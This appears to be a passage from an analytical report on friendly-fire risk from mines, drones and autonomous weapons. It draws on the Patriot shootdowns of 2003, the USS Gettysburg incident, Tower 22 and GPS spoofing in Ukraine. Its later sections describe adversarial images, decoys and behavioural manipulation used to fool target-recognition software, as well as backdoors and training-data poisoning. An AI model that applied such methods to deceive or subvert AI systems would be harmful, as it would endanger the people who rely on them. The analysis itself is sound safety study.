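Duds also delayed the army. The 1st Cavalry Division entered Kuwait along a dry riverbed, the Wadi al Batin, where American bomblets covered twenty miles of the route. Its tracked vehicles drove through without a problem. The division then chose the same route for its supplies, which travelled mostly in wheeled vehicles, and disposal teams needed about five days to clear two lanes. Elsewhere the XVIII Airborne Corps had to move a command post because of American duds, and fear of unexploded munitions stopped ground movement in some places.

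This is the accidental mining described earlier, on a large scale and with a known cause, and it also changed how commanders fought. According to a report by several services, commanders "were afraid to use conventional and scatterable mines because of their potential for fratricide", and poor training contributed to the fear. Some hesitated to fire cluster munitions at ground they expected to cross. Human Rights Watch writes that Central Command, which ran the war, cut back air-dropped cluster bombs during the ground offensive for the same reason. An army may therefore lose the use of both a weapon and the ground it was fired at if it cannot trust the weapon to stop being dangerous.

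### Mines with sensors, mines with operators and drones that wait

After the war, military reports asked for scatterable mines that soldiers could turn off to let friendly troops through and then turn on again. The American Spider system partly meets that request by leaving the decision to fire to a person. *Spider Increment 1A M7E1 Network Command Munition*, from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes a field of up to 63 ground units, each with up to six small grenade launchers. An operator controls all of them from a remote station. In 2012 DOT&E credited Spider with positive human control of its munitions, which earlier antipersonnel systems had lacked.

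In a test with soldiers at Fort Campbell in October 2018, the control station of an upgraded version completed 59% of its missions without a failure of an essential function; the requirement was 91%. DOT&E rated the system neither effective nor suitable for operations, and noted that leaders did not trust it because it was unreliable and complex.

The danger to friendly troops depends largely on what the munitions do when the control station fails. If they fire only on command, the unit loses their protection, but soldiers can walk through the field without setting them off. If they can also fire by themselves, they may stay live with nobody able to stop them. The Pentagon faced this choice in 2002, when its programme to replace older mines with operator-controlled ones was on hold while officials decided whether to let soldiers switch off the operator's role, so that the mines would explode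 on contact.

Russia's POM-3, a scatterable antipersonnel mine that Russian forces have used in Ukraine since 2022, relies on a sensor instead of an operator. The sensor detects footsteps through vibrations in the ground. According to Russian descriptions, the mine's electronics can distinguish a person from other sources of vibration, but no public trial like Spider's supports this. Even if it is true, it does not protect Russian infantry, because their footsteps shake the ground in the same way as those of Ukrainian soldiers.

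Both sides in Ukraine also land small attack drones beside roads, with the motors off and the camera on, and launch them again when a vehicle approaches. A drone uses far less power on the ground than in the air, so it can wait much longer than it can fly. A person usually watches the video, often through a fibre-optic cable that jamming cannot affect, and can let a friendly truck pass if the picture is clear enough to recognise it. If software decided whether to attack, the drone would threaten every vehicle on the road much as an antitank mine does.

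It is unclear whether the law would treat such a drone as a mine. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* defines a mine as a munition on or near the ground that is exploded by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person or vehicle. A drone that waits for an operator's command does not fit that definition. One that attacks passing vehicles by itself comes closer, but it takes off and flies to its target before it explodes. The classification matters to friendly troops because the protocol requires armies to record mines delivered from a distance.

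### How far the comparison holds

The 1991 record is most useful for estimating how many weapons are still live when troops arrive (s in the formula above). A commander who had relied on the official self-destruct rate would probably have greatly underestimated how many mines would outlast their timers. There is little reason to trust a manufacturer's figure for a drone's shutdown timer more than that rate until somebody has tested the timer in the cold, in mud and after a hard landing. A drone that crashes with its warhead intact is also a dud, like an unexploded bomblet.

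Armies need to keep records of drones too, but a drone, unlike a Gator, can move after its last report. Once engineers had cleared two lanes through the Wadi al Batin, supply trucks could use them, but a drone that is outside a cleared lane in the morning may be over it by noon. In 2002 the Pentagon was already funding research on antitank mines that would hop across the ground to close gaps in a minefield, which would have caused the same problem.

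The comparison is weaker still for weapons that search for targets. Soldiers in 1991 could lower their risk by touching nothing, staying in armoured vehicles or keeping to cleared routes, because a mine or a dud harms only those who come close to it. A weapon that searches for targets may find soldiers who have taken all these precautions. Drones in flight, however, come down within hours, which limits the danger.

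Unlike a pressure fuze, an autonomous weapon's software can also change after the weapon is in place. If there is still a link, the owner might update the weapon to ignore a new type of friendly vehicle or order it to shut down. An enemy who gains access might change its targets. The Gulf War offers no evidence on either possibility, because nobody could reprogram a Gator mine once it had landed.

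The 1991 Gulf War cannot show how often an autonomous weapon would mistake friendly troops for the enemy, because the mines and bomblets used in it did not distinguish between them. Recognition software could reduce fratricide well below what a minefield of the same size would cause, if it works on soldiers who are muddy, half hidden and possibly wearing captured equipment.

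## Whether a weapon can tell friendly troops from the enemy

Unlike a mine, a weapon that identified its targets could let friendly troops pass. The troops might identify themselves by a coded signal, a reported position or a marking, or the weapon's software might recognise their appearance. Either method would lower q, the chance that a weapon attacks friendly troops it encounters. The best-documented failures of identification come from air defence, where the task ought to be easier because an aircraft has room for a good radio and trees don't hide it.

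### Signals, positions and markings

Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft, vehicle or soldier sends back a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence of a friend, but a missing reply is only weak evidence of an enemy, because it may also mean a civilian or a friend whose transponder is broken, switched off or loaded with an out-of-date code. IFF can therefore identify only friends, and a weapon that relies on it needs a separate rule for everyone who does not reply.

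That rule would apply to many soldiers on foot. Each would have to carry a transponder, keep it charged and load the current code. The enemy might detect the transponder's radio reply, so troops approaching a trench may prefer to keep the transponder off. Jamming can also block both the query and the reply. If the transponders of only 95 soldiers in a company of 100 work, and the weapon attacks anyone who fails to answer, the other five are targets however good the encryption is.

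In a position-reporting system, a device finds its location by satellite and sends it over a network, so that other units see it on a map. The map is always somewhat out of date. In five minutes a soldier walking at 5 km/h covers about 400 metres, and a vehicle at 40 km/h covers more than three kilometres. Jamming can also block the satellite signal or the report, and a weapon without a link has only the positions stored in it at launch.

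In the Iraqi city of Nasiriyah on 23 March 2003, outdated information about where troops were led American forces to fire on their own side. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, describes how one company of US Marines crossed a bridge while another, fighting behind it, did not know where the first had gone. The second company called for air support, and the pilots of the A-10 attack aircraft were told that no friendly forces were north of the bridge. When the Marines there tried to retreat, the second company, not recognising them, asked the pilots to stop them from crossing back. American fire killed at least 10 Marines, and about 20 minutes passed before anyone realised what was happening. An autonomous weapon programmed with the same information would have treated the area north of the bridge as enemy ground.

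Soldiers can mark themselves and their vehicles without a network, using coloured tape, bright panels, or patches and flashing beacons that show up in infrared. The marking must suit the weapon's sensor. A beacon that is bright in night-vision goggles may be invisible to a thermal camera, which detects heat. Mud, smoke or a rucksack can hide a patch, an enemy with the right goggles can see a beacon, and anyone can copy coloured tape.

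Even when someone sees a marking, it may not prevent an attack. Near Basra on 28 March 2003, two A-10 pilots noticed orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was a coalition identification panel. They asked their controller, who wrongly told them that no friendly vehicles were near. The pilots decided that the orange objects were rockets, which they had been expecting to find, and attacked. They killed one British soldier, wounded four and destroyed two armoured vehicles.

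People made all these mistakes, and software should be compared with that record rather than with perfection. CNA attributes 19 of 109 American casualties in the major combat phase of 2003, or 17%, to fratricide. It considers fratricide easier to reduce than civilian casualties, because friendly forces can share information and carry identification equipment. It reports that better technology, training and procedures made fratricide less of a concern fairly early. Some of that improvement may also have come from the shift from fast advances against a regular army to fighting insurgents.

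### Recognising a soldier and recognising an enemy

Image-recognition software learns from labelled pictures to assign part of a camera image to a class, such as "person" or "tank", and to score how well it fits. An autonomous weapon might attack when the score passes a set threshold. A helmet, a rifle and a human outline may be enough for the software to classify someone as a soldier, but they do not show which army the soldier belongs to.

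In Ukraine, the two armies can be hard to tell apart by sight. Their camouflage looks much the same under a layer of mud, and both use Soviet-designed tanks and troop carriers as well as vehicles captured from each other. Even software that recognises a T-72 tank without error cannot tell from the type of tank alone which side is using it.

Distance makes this worse. By a rough calculation, a drone camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view covers about 346 metres of ground at a distance of 300 metres, or 5.5 pixels per metre. A standing soldier is then about ten pixels tall, which may be enough to detect a person, but a strip of tape 10 centimetres wide takes up only about half a pixel. At 30 metres the tape is five or six pixels wide, but a drone flying at 15 metres per second is then two seconds from impact. A zoom lens would help, but it would narrow the view.

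Smoke, branches and the edge of a trench have a similar effect, often hiding the armband that would have identified a friend while leaving enough of the body visible for software to detect a person. The number of soldiers the software finds in a test is therefore a poor measure of the danger to the army that owns it. Testers would also need to count how often it marked that army's soldiers as targets, including soldiers who were crawling, half hidden or wearing captured jackets.

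Detection itself can go wrong. In October 2020 an executive of a military sensor company presented an algorithm that he claimed could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the demonstration video, the algorithm marked a person walking through a parking lot and a tree as identical targets, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*. One demonstration from 2020 does not show what current software can do, but it illustrates Arthur Holland Michel's point, in a UNIDIR study the magazine covers, that real battlefields always vary more than the limited data on which developers train and check a system.

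People often judge allegiance by location and behaviour, but these judgements can also be wrong. In Kunar, Afghanistan, in May 2011, American soldiers saw four figures apparently digging near a place they had been attacked from before. They mistook an object on one figure's back for a weapon. The soldiers were looking at girls aged 6 to 17 who were cutting grass with sickles. The resulting attack killed one girl and wounded four.

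The quadcopters near Bakhmut, if Kokhanovskyy's account is right, relied on location almost entirely, which works only until friendly infantry arrive.

An unmanned weapon has one advantage over a frightened soldier. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* relays an argument by Larry Lewis, who wrote the CNA study, that an army can let a machine wait or move closer for a better look because no one dies if the machine is lost. By the pixel arithmetic above, moving closer could help a great deal. But a single-use drone near the end of its battery has little time for a second look.

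### The Tornado taken for a missile

Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires interceptors at aircraft and missiles. Each Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within eleven days.

The first was a British Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, after a mission over Iraq. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, received no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The interceptor hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both crew members.

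The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the criteria the Patriot's computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. Programmers had based these on the many such missiles available worldwide rather than on those Iraq was known to have, and the criteria were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them.

An IFF reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form, would have prevented the classification. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. It thought the most likely cause was a power failure of a kind that the cockpit might not display. There were procedures for returning without IFF, but a crew could follow them only if they knew their IFF had failed. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode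 1, a simpler unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft were using. Those codes might have given the battery another way to identify the Tornado, unless the same fault had also stopped its Mode 1 replies.

The battery also had poor communications. Its own equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the unit worked largely on its own. The weapon was not autonomous, because the crew decided to launch, and they had about a minute to do so. The board believed that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

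Brookings judges that automation alone was probably enough to cause this shootdown. The inquiry supports a more limited claim, that the software made the false identification, partly because a transponder was not working, and people then acted on it with almost nothing to check it against. FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained. The board considered them fully trained, though in generic threats rather than in spotting false alarms.

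### The false track and the automatic shot

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back from a bombing mission over Baghdad. Patriot batteries had moved up to the Karbala Gap in central Iraq, where American commanders feared chemical attacks on their advancing troops. According to CNA, a radar plane had tracked both jets and reported them as friendly. The Patriot system also tracked them, but as unknown aircraft, and did not match its tracks to the radar plane's.

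The system then misclassified the leading jet as a ballistic missile that would land inside the area it was defending. The operator ordered the firing units to switch to "operate" mode. A few seconds later the system fired automatically, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Nathan White. The operator had not examined the track before giving the order or followed the available information, which included the jets' identification as friendly.

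Accounts differ on whether a person authorised the attack on that target. Brookings, drawing on a later CNA report, writes that the Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved. In CNA's 2018 account, a person only changed the mode, and the machine completed the attack. That would make it supervised autonomous fire, in which the supervisor had a few seconds to notice an error he had no particular reason to suspect. In both accounts, nobody checked the target independently.

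The source of the false missile track is less certain. Theodore Postol, a weapons expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that when two similar radars in the same operating mode track one aircraft, their signals can combine into a "ghost" that looks like a ballistic missile. A military investigation blamed operators at two Patriot batteries, according to a December 2004 Washington Post article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed Patriot's performance for the Pentagon, found that the data were often insufficient to establish the exact causes.

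The board counted a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery because the pilot mistook it for an enemy missile site.

### Two in eleven, or two in 41,000

Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 2 of 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friends. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. The system looks far safer when its errors are measured against flights rather than engagements.

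Both figures are correct. The first is the chance that a target Patriot fired on was friendly, and the second is the chance that Patriot shot down any given friendly flight. They differ so much because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and even a tiny error rate across that many flights can produce almost as many wrong shots as right ones. The same imbalance makes the lack of an IFF reply a poor sign of an enemy. If IFF had failed on only 1% of sorties, 410 friendly flights would have sent no reply, compared with nine enemy missiles.

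Neither figure is the q in the earlier formula, because many of the 41,000 flights may never have come near a Patriot battery, while others passed several. Given the millions of possible encounters mentioned earlier, the error rate per encounter would be about one in a million or lower.

The total of eleven probably also leaves out some shots. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), published by Military.com, cites a log entry from about twelve hours before the Tornado's loss, which says that a battery "auto engaged a spurious track" and fired before the crew could override it. Counting that shot would make three wrong engagements out of twelve. The Defense Science Board's list of briefings includes one on Patriot "Volleys 2-15", which suggests there were at least 15 volleys, though several may have been fired at the same target.

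The proportion of friends to enemies matters even more on ground that an army is about to take, because it shifts from mostly enemies to mostly friends as the troops arrive. Suppose a weapon attacks 90% of the enemy soldiers it sees and 2% of the friendly ones. These rates are invented, and the table assumes the weapon has enough ammunition for every attack.

| Stage | Enemies seen | Friends seen | Attacks on enemies | Attacks on friends | Share of attacks on friends |
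|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advance | 40 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0% |
| During the fight | 20 | 20 | 18 | 0.4 | 2% |
| After the position falls | 1 | 100 | 0.9 | 2 | 69% |

The software is equally accurate in all three rows. An army that judged it by its results before the advance would see an excellent record and would have no warning of the results in the last row.

### Trusting the machine

The Patriot crews acted as they had been trained. The British inquiry found that they had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board likewise found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software. This design suited heavy missile attacks, but it was poorly suited to a month of war with nine enemy missiles and tens of thousands of friendly flights.

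The US military had already met this problem in the 1991 Gulf War, when stray signals from radar planes, jamming pods and even airport radars caused Patriot radars to register false targets. The US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* records that at first computers directed the batteries' responses and soldiers had no part in the decision to fire. Units later switched to manual mode.

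Having a person watch an automatic system does not restore the judgement that automation replaced. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who helped the US Army study the 2003 incidents, concluded that people are very poor at monitoring a machine and intervening when it errs. An operator who has seen the software classify thousands of tracks correctly has little practice at overriding it, and may have only seconds to do so when it is wrong.

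After 2003 the Army restricted automatic fire. Brookings reports that, to reduce fratricide, the Army's air-defence manual allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. Crews may use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically do. But the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Because the rule depends on the system's classification, it doesn't protect a friendly aircraft misclassified as one of these missiles unless someone checks the classification before the system fires.

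The same difficulty would arise with a ground weapon that fired automatically at tanks but needed permission to attack people. If its software mistook a friendly ambulance for a tank, the weapon would fire on it automatically.

### The Gettysburg and the jets over Kuwait

Two decades later, the crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one of their own side's jets. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the ship was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. The crew fired missiles at two of the F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier and targeted a third. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew of two had ejected, and another passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

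The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. The press release from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, weak backup among the cruiser's crew and poor cohesion in the strike group. Press accounts of the full investigation give equipment a much larger role in the incident than the release does.

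According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF had failed intermittently in several ways, such as displaying old data or not matching its replies to the radar tracks. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF fault came from software problems across the fleet, not just on this cruiser. The Navy had spent over $55 million correcting these and other defects in the ships' combat system.

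The crew on watch did not know that IFF was failing. They had just taken over in a shift change, and the jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, although "multiple data points" should have indicated that they were friendly (The Washington Times, 2025). Investigators described the crew's "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working (Air Force Times, 2025). Because the crew trusted the equipment, the missing replies misled them, much as they had misled the Patriot crew facing the Tornado. If the crew had known that IFF was unreliable, they could have inferred almost nothing from a missing reply.

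Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. Even so, the officer in charge of the battle watch did not order a ceasefire until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, long after both missiles had finished their flights.

Faulty displays and unmatched tracks contributed to the loss, but the commanding officer made the decision to fire. Investigators held him responsible and judged the decision "neither responsible nor prudent", given everything available to him. The case is therefore evidence about people acting on bad identification data. If an autonomous weapon had used the same data, no officer would have had the chance to question it.

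Much less is known about the loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026, during combat with Iran. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), by CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, stated that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down the fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

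Later reports suggested that the "air defences" involved were a fighter, not missile batteries on the ground. According to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired three air-to-air missiles while responding to Iranian drones. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* found this consistent with the damage to one jet but could not confirm it. Air Data News reported that the investigation was continuing and that neither government had publicly confirmed which aircraft or weapon was involved.

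If a pilot fired, the pilot probably misidentified the target in a sky full of drones, though a faulty display or a missing IFF reply may have contributed to the mistake. Without official findings on the cause, the incident cannot count as evidence for or against automatic weapons.

### When an enemy passes for a friend

A weapon can also err by sparing an enemy. On 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan. The next day Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, quoted two anonymous officials, who said in a preliminary explanation that the defenders might have confused the drone with an American one returning to the base at the same time, and so did not try to shoot it down.

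The Army's later investigation gives a different account. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the report, which is more than 4,500 pages long, although the Army withheld over half of it. At 5:30 a.m. the watch crew saw an American drone finish its flight. A minute later an unknown object appeared on their screen, approaching from the south, but the crew and their surveillance camera were following the friendly drone as it came in to land. Four minutes after that, the attacking drone exploded in the living quarters, killing three people and wounding more than 70.

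Investigators faulted the crew for a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". Crew members said they had not seen the drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or considered too far away to matter. In the Post's account, nobody mistook the hostile drone for an American one. The friendly drone may have distracted the crew, and the attackers may have timed the strike to exploit that distraction. Exhaustion, inadequate drills and radars that could not classify objects as drones also contributed.

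The first reports were also misleading about the defences. Tower 22 had electronic equipment to disable or divert drones but nothing to shoot them down, because the Army's regional command had refused a request for such a system four months earlier. A correct identification would still have given the sleeping troops up to four minutes to take cover.

Tower 22 is a better example of an unknown object that nobody identified than of an enemy mistaken for a friend. An autonomous weapon would meet unknown objects constantly, and its designers must decide in advance whether it attacks them. If it does, it could hit friendly soldiers whose transponders have failed, but if it holds fire, enemy soldiers could get past it because they look ambiguous, whether by accident, because they are driving a captured vehicle, or through deliberate deception.

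Designers can raise the score that the software requires before an attack, so that the weapon attacks fewer friendly troops but also spares more enemies. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts attacks on friendly soldiers from 2% of those seen to 0.2%, and attacks on enemies from 90% to 45%. In the last row of the table, the expected attacks on friends fall from 2 to 0.2. The army would need twice as many weapons to hit as many enemies as before, which would raise the figure to 0.4, still a fifth of what it was. How much a real system would gain from a stricter threshold depends on how different the two armies look to its sensors. If both are covered in the same mud and drive the same type of tank, a stricter threshold may reduce attacks on both about equally.

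## How an enemy can turn the weapons on their owners

An enemy can disable an autonomous weapon, divert it, or make it attack the army that launched it. News reports tend to call all three "hijacking", although they differ greatly in difficulty and in how much evidence there is for them.

Armies in Ukraine disable drones every day, mostly by jamming the radio link to the pilot. Mint's *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future of warfare* quotes an officer in Ukraine's drone forces who says 70% to 95% of radio-controlled drones in his sector are suppressed. Phantom Defense, a Ukrainian maker of jammers, claims to have neutralised about 7,500 of the more than 11,500 Russian drones its equipment detected in a year, and says it confirmed this by intercepting the drones' video. The officer and the company both have an interest in high figures, but they claim only that the drones failed.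 A drone that loses its pilot does not start attacking its own side, and someone who can watch its video cannot necessarily steer it.

Diversion is also well documented, but there is no confirmed public case of an army making its enemy's autonomous weapons attack their owners. An enemy could try to do this by feeding the weapons false positions, deceiving their recognition software, hacking that software, or capturing the weapons.

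### False positions

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. These signals are weak when they reach the ground, so a transmitter within range can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). A spoofed receiver computes the wrong position, and the autopilot then changes course to correct an error that does not exist. Spoofing requires a transmitter within range and a weapon that relies on signals the enemy can imitate, but no access to the weapon's software.

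Ukraine has used spoofing on a large scale to divert Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia builds as the Geran-2. *Lost and spoofed* (Vakulina, 2024) reports that Ukraine counted 23 of 105 drones as "lost" on 2 October 2024, meaning that they were not shot down but did not reach their targets, and 50 of 110 two months later. According to Ukrainian figures in UNITED24 Media, spoofing diverted 95 of the 188 Shaheds in the record attack of 26 November, and air defences shot down 76.

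The totals for lost drones include decoys, and some drones break down, so a lost drone was not necessarily diverted. Mint notes that it can be hard to tell interference from a failure in flight, and Ukraine does not publish how often each causes a loss.

Counts from Belarus, a Russian ally, are better evidence because they do not come from Ukraine's armed forces. The Belarusian Hajun Project, an independent monitoring group, recorded 9 drones entering the country in July 2024, 49 in October and 151 in November, 148 of them Shaheds. Russia launched over 2,500 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine that November, so about 6% ended up over Belarus. Belarus scrambled jets, which the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, took as a sign that Russia had not foreseen the problem or warned Belarus. John Hardie, an analyst Vakulina interviewed, said spoofing works best when it pulls a drone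 off course gradually. That could be why so many drift into Belarus instead of turning back to Russia.

Ukrainian drones have also hit Ukraine's allies. On 7 May 2026 three crossed from Russia into Latvia, and one exploded at an oil storage site, damaging empty tanks and starting a small fire. Another had hit the chimney of an Estonian power station in March. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* reports that Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia diverted the May drones deliberately, but notes that the diversion may also have been an accidental side effect of Russian defences. It also relays a conjecture that Russian jamming left a drone to rely on onboard AI, which then mistook the Latvian terminal for a similar-looking Russian one. If that is right, a weapon cut off from its operators selected a target in a friendly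 country. Nobody has published evidence from the wreckage to confirm it.

The closest reported case to a diverted weapon striking its owner involves a ballistic missile. A commander in Night Watch, the Ukrainian unit that operates a spoofing system called Lima, said Lima had diverted two Russian Oreshnik missiles aimed at Kyiv on 24 May 2026. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, one hit garages and the other broke up and fell on Russian-occupied ground, where observers did not rule out that it had struck Russian troops. Vladimir Putin said Russia had deliberately aimed at places where it could observe the results. The New York Times could not verify the commander's account or the makers' claim, repeated in TechRadar's *No bullets, no interceptors*, that Lima diverted more than 10,000 drones in the first three months of 2026.

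### When the diverted weapon searches for targets

A Shahed that flies to fixed coordinates is likely to hit a field if it miscalculates its position, but an autonomous weapon that searches for targets would search the wrong area and attack whatever it recognised as a target there.

Suppose a drone is allowed to attack only between two and four kilometres east of its owners' trench. Its software compares the position computed by its receiver with those limits. If false signals shift that position three kilometres to the east, the drone will treat everything from one kilometre behind the trench to one kilometre in front of it as its search area, even though the software is applying the limits correctly.

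The enemy would struggle to introduce an error of that size during a flight of a few minutes, because software can detect a sudden jump in position. But once a friendly squad has moved to within 300 metres of the search area, an error of 300 metres is enough to make the weapon search the ground where the squad is. The enemy's task therefore gets easier as friendly troops advance, even if his equipment has not improved.

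Jamming alone might cause a comparable error. Adevărul's *Sistemul de război electronic ucrainean înnebunește armele rusești*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Politico, reports that a Russian missile drifts about two kilometres for every 100 kilometres it flies without satellite signals. At that rate, a drone would be 200 metres off after ten kilometres. A small drone may have cheaper motion sensors and drift more, although it can use a camera to correct its position.

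Satellite signals also supply the time. Ukraine's General Staff warned civilians that electronic warfare could disrupt the clocks on their phones as well as their location. If a weapon used these signals to time its shutdown, an enemy might be able to postpone the shutdown. An independent clock inside the weapon would prevent this and would need to be accurate only to within a few minutes.

Spoofing near the front is difficult for the enemy too. Adevărul reports that it is much harder to create zones without usable signals where the two sides' positions are divided. Ukrainian officers told Mint that Lima sometimes interferes with their own drones. An army that spoofs enemy drones over ground its own autonomous weapons are searching could therefore divert those weapons as well.

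The usual defence is an antenna with several elements, which can detect the direction of a false signal and reduce its effect. Night Watch found Chinese-made antennas of this kind in Russian weapons at the end of 2024 and, with Lima's manufacturer, took three months to work out how to counter them. Russia has since increased the number of elements from four to eight, then 16 and now 32, each time in response to an update of Lima.

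A weapon can also navigate without satellites. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian system that uses a neural network to navigate by camera, even when the enemy jams every radio and satellite link. Kyiv's experience suggests that such guidance can defeat spoofing. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, the presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says that electronic defences protect the capital against Shaheds that depend on satellite or radio guidance, but that autonomous ones still strike the city "practically 'at random'". If he is right, those drones resist interference but do not hit their targets reliably, so they could still endanger friendly troops nearby.

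### Deceiving the recognition software

An enemy can deceive a weapon even if the weapon's position data is exact. To do so, the enemy must know or guess how the software identifies targets and be able to put something misleading in front of the sensor. The weapon may then fail to recognize a real target, attack a decoy or classify a friend as an enemy.

Small changes to an image can be enough to mislead a weapon's software. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper by Vignard for UNIDIR, describes inputs altered so slightly that a person notices nothing, yet the software assigns them to a class the attacker chose. Scharre cites an experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) in which neural networks identified images that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. Raising the confidence threshold for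 an attack does little against images misclassified with such high confidence.

The best-known physical demonstrations used civilian systems. Researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph. Others stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object-recognition program classified the apple as an iPod. Popular Science describes both tests. They show that such deceptions can work, but not how often they would work in varying light, at different angles or against a military sensor.

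Distance makes it harder to fool a drone with small markings. By the calculation in the previous section, a strip of tape that can make a car's camera misread a digit covers less than a pixel for a drone 300 metres away. A printed pattern on a soldier's back might therefore have no effect until the drone is close, when its software may already have chosen a target. A full-size dummy tank is visible from much farther away, and a heater inside can make it look plausible to a thermal camera too.

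Decoys are widely used. *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (Trench Art, 2025) reports that 196 of the 466 Shaheds Russia launched in one night in December 2025 were decoys. They are meant to draw fire from Ukrainian air defences, so the figure shows that an army considers decoys worth building in quantity, but not how often they deceive recognition software on an attacking drone.

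An enemy can hide a target or set up a decoy more easily than make the weapon attack its owners, because the enemy usually cannot change how the owners' vehicles look. The enemy could, however, copy a marking that the weapon uses to recognize friendly troops. The army would then have to let some enemy soldiers pass or introduce a new marking. If it introduced a new one, the weapon would treat any friendly squad that had not yet received it as a target.

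Behavioural manipulation exploits a weapon's predictable responses without breaking into its software, and it can endanger friendly troops even when the weapon does not mistake them for the enemy. If a drone reliably attacks tanks, for example, the enemy can leave a dummy tank beside a trench before abandoning it. Friendly infantry who take the trench and shelter there are then in danger when the drone attacks the dummy. Because the software has not mistaken anyone for the enemy, an army could measure q, the misidentification rate in the earlier formula, perfectly in trials without discovering this danger.

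Scharre offers the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a possible civilian case. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 10% in minutes, and the first official report attributed the start of the crash to one automated sale. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market. By their account, he did not need to break into anyone else's computer, because other firms' programs would react to the orders he placed. The futures regulator's head of enforcement considered his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for one of the conditions behind the crash. Other research points to several causes.

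Designers can train the software on decoys and require a camera, a thermal sensor and perhaps radar to agree before the weapon attacks. They could also make its behaviour less regular, so that an enemy has less to exploit, but its operators may then be unable to predict that behaviour well enough to keep control of it.

### Getting into the software

An enemy with access to the software could in principle make the weapon do anything its hardware allows, without staging anything on the battlefield. VICE's *When the Killer Robots Arrive, They’ll Get Hacked* quotes the strategist P. W. Singer, who gave the example of recoding all American systems as Chinese ones and called this "ultimate co-option".

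The enemy first needs a way in, such as the radio link that carries commands, an infected update, or a hidden entrance (a backdoor) that a supplier has built into a component. Long before anyone launches the weapon, he might also tamper with the images the software learns from, so that it misclassifies a certain vehicle. Vignard points out that much of the technology comes from private companies that did not design it to military security standards. Russian weapons used in the war in Ukraine contain Chinese antennas and, in the case of the Zaporizhzhia drone, an American computer, which shows dependence on foreign suppliers but not the presence of a backdoor.

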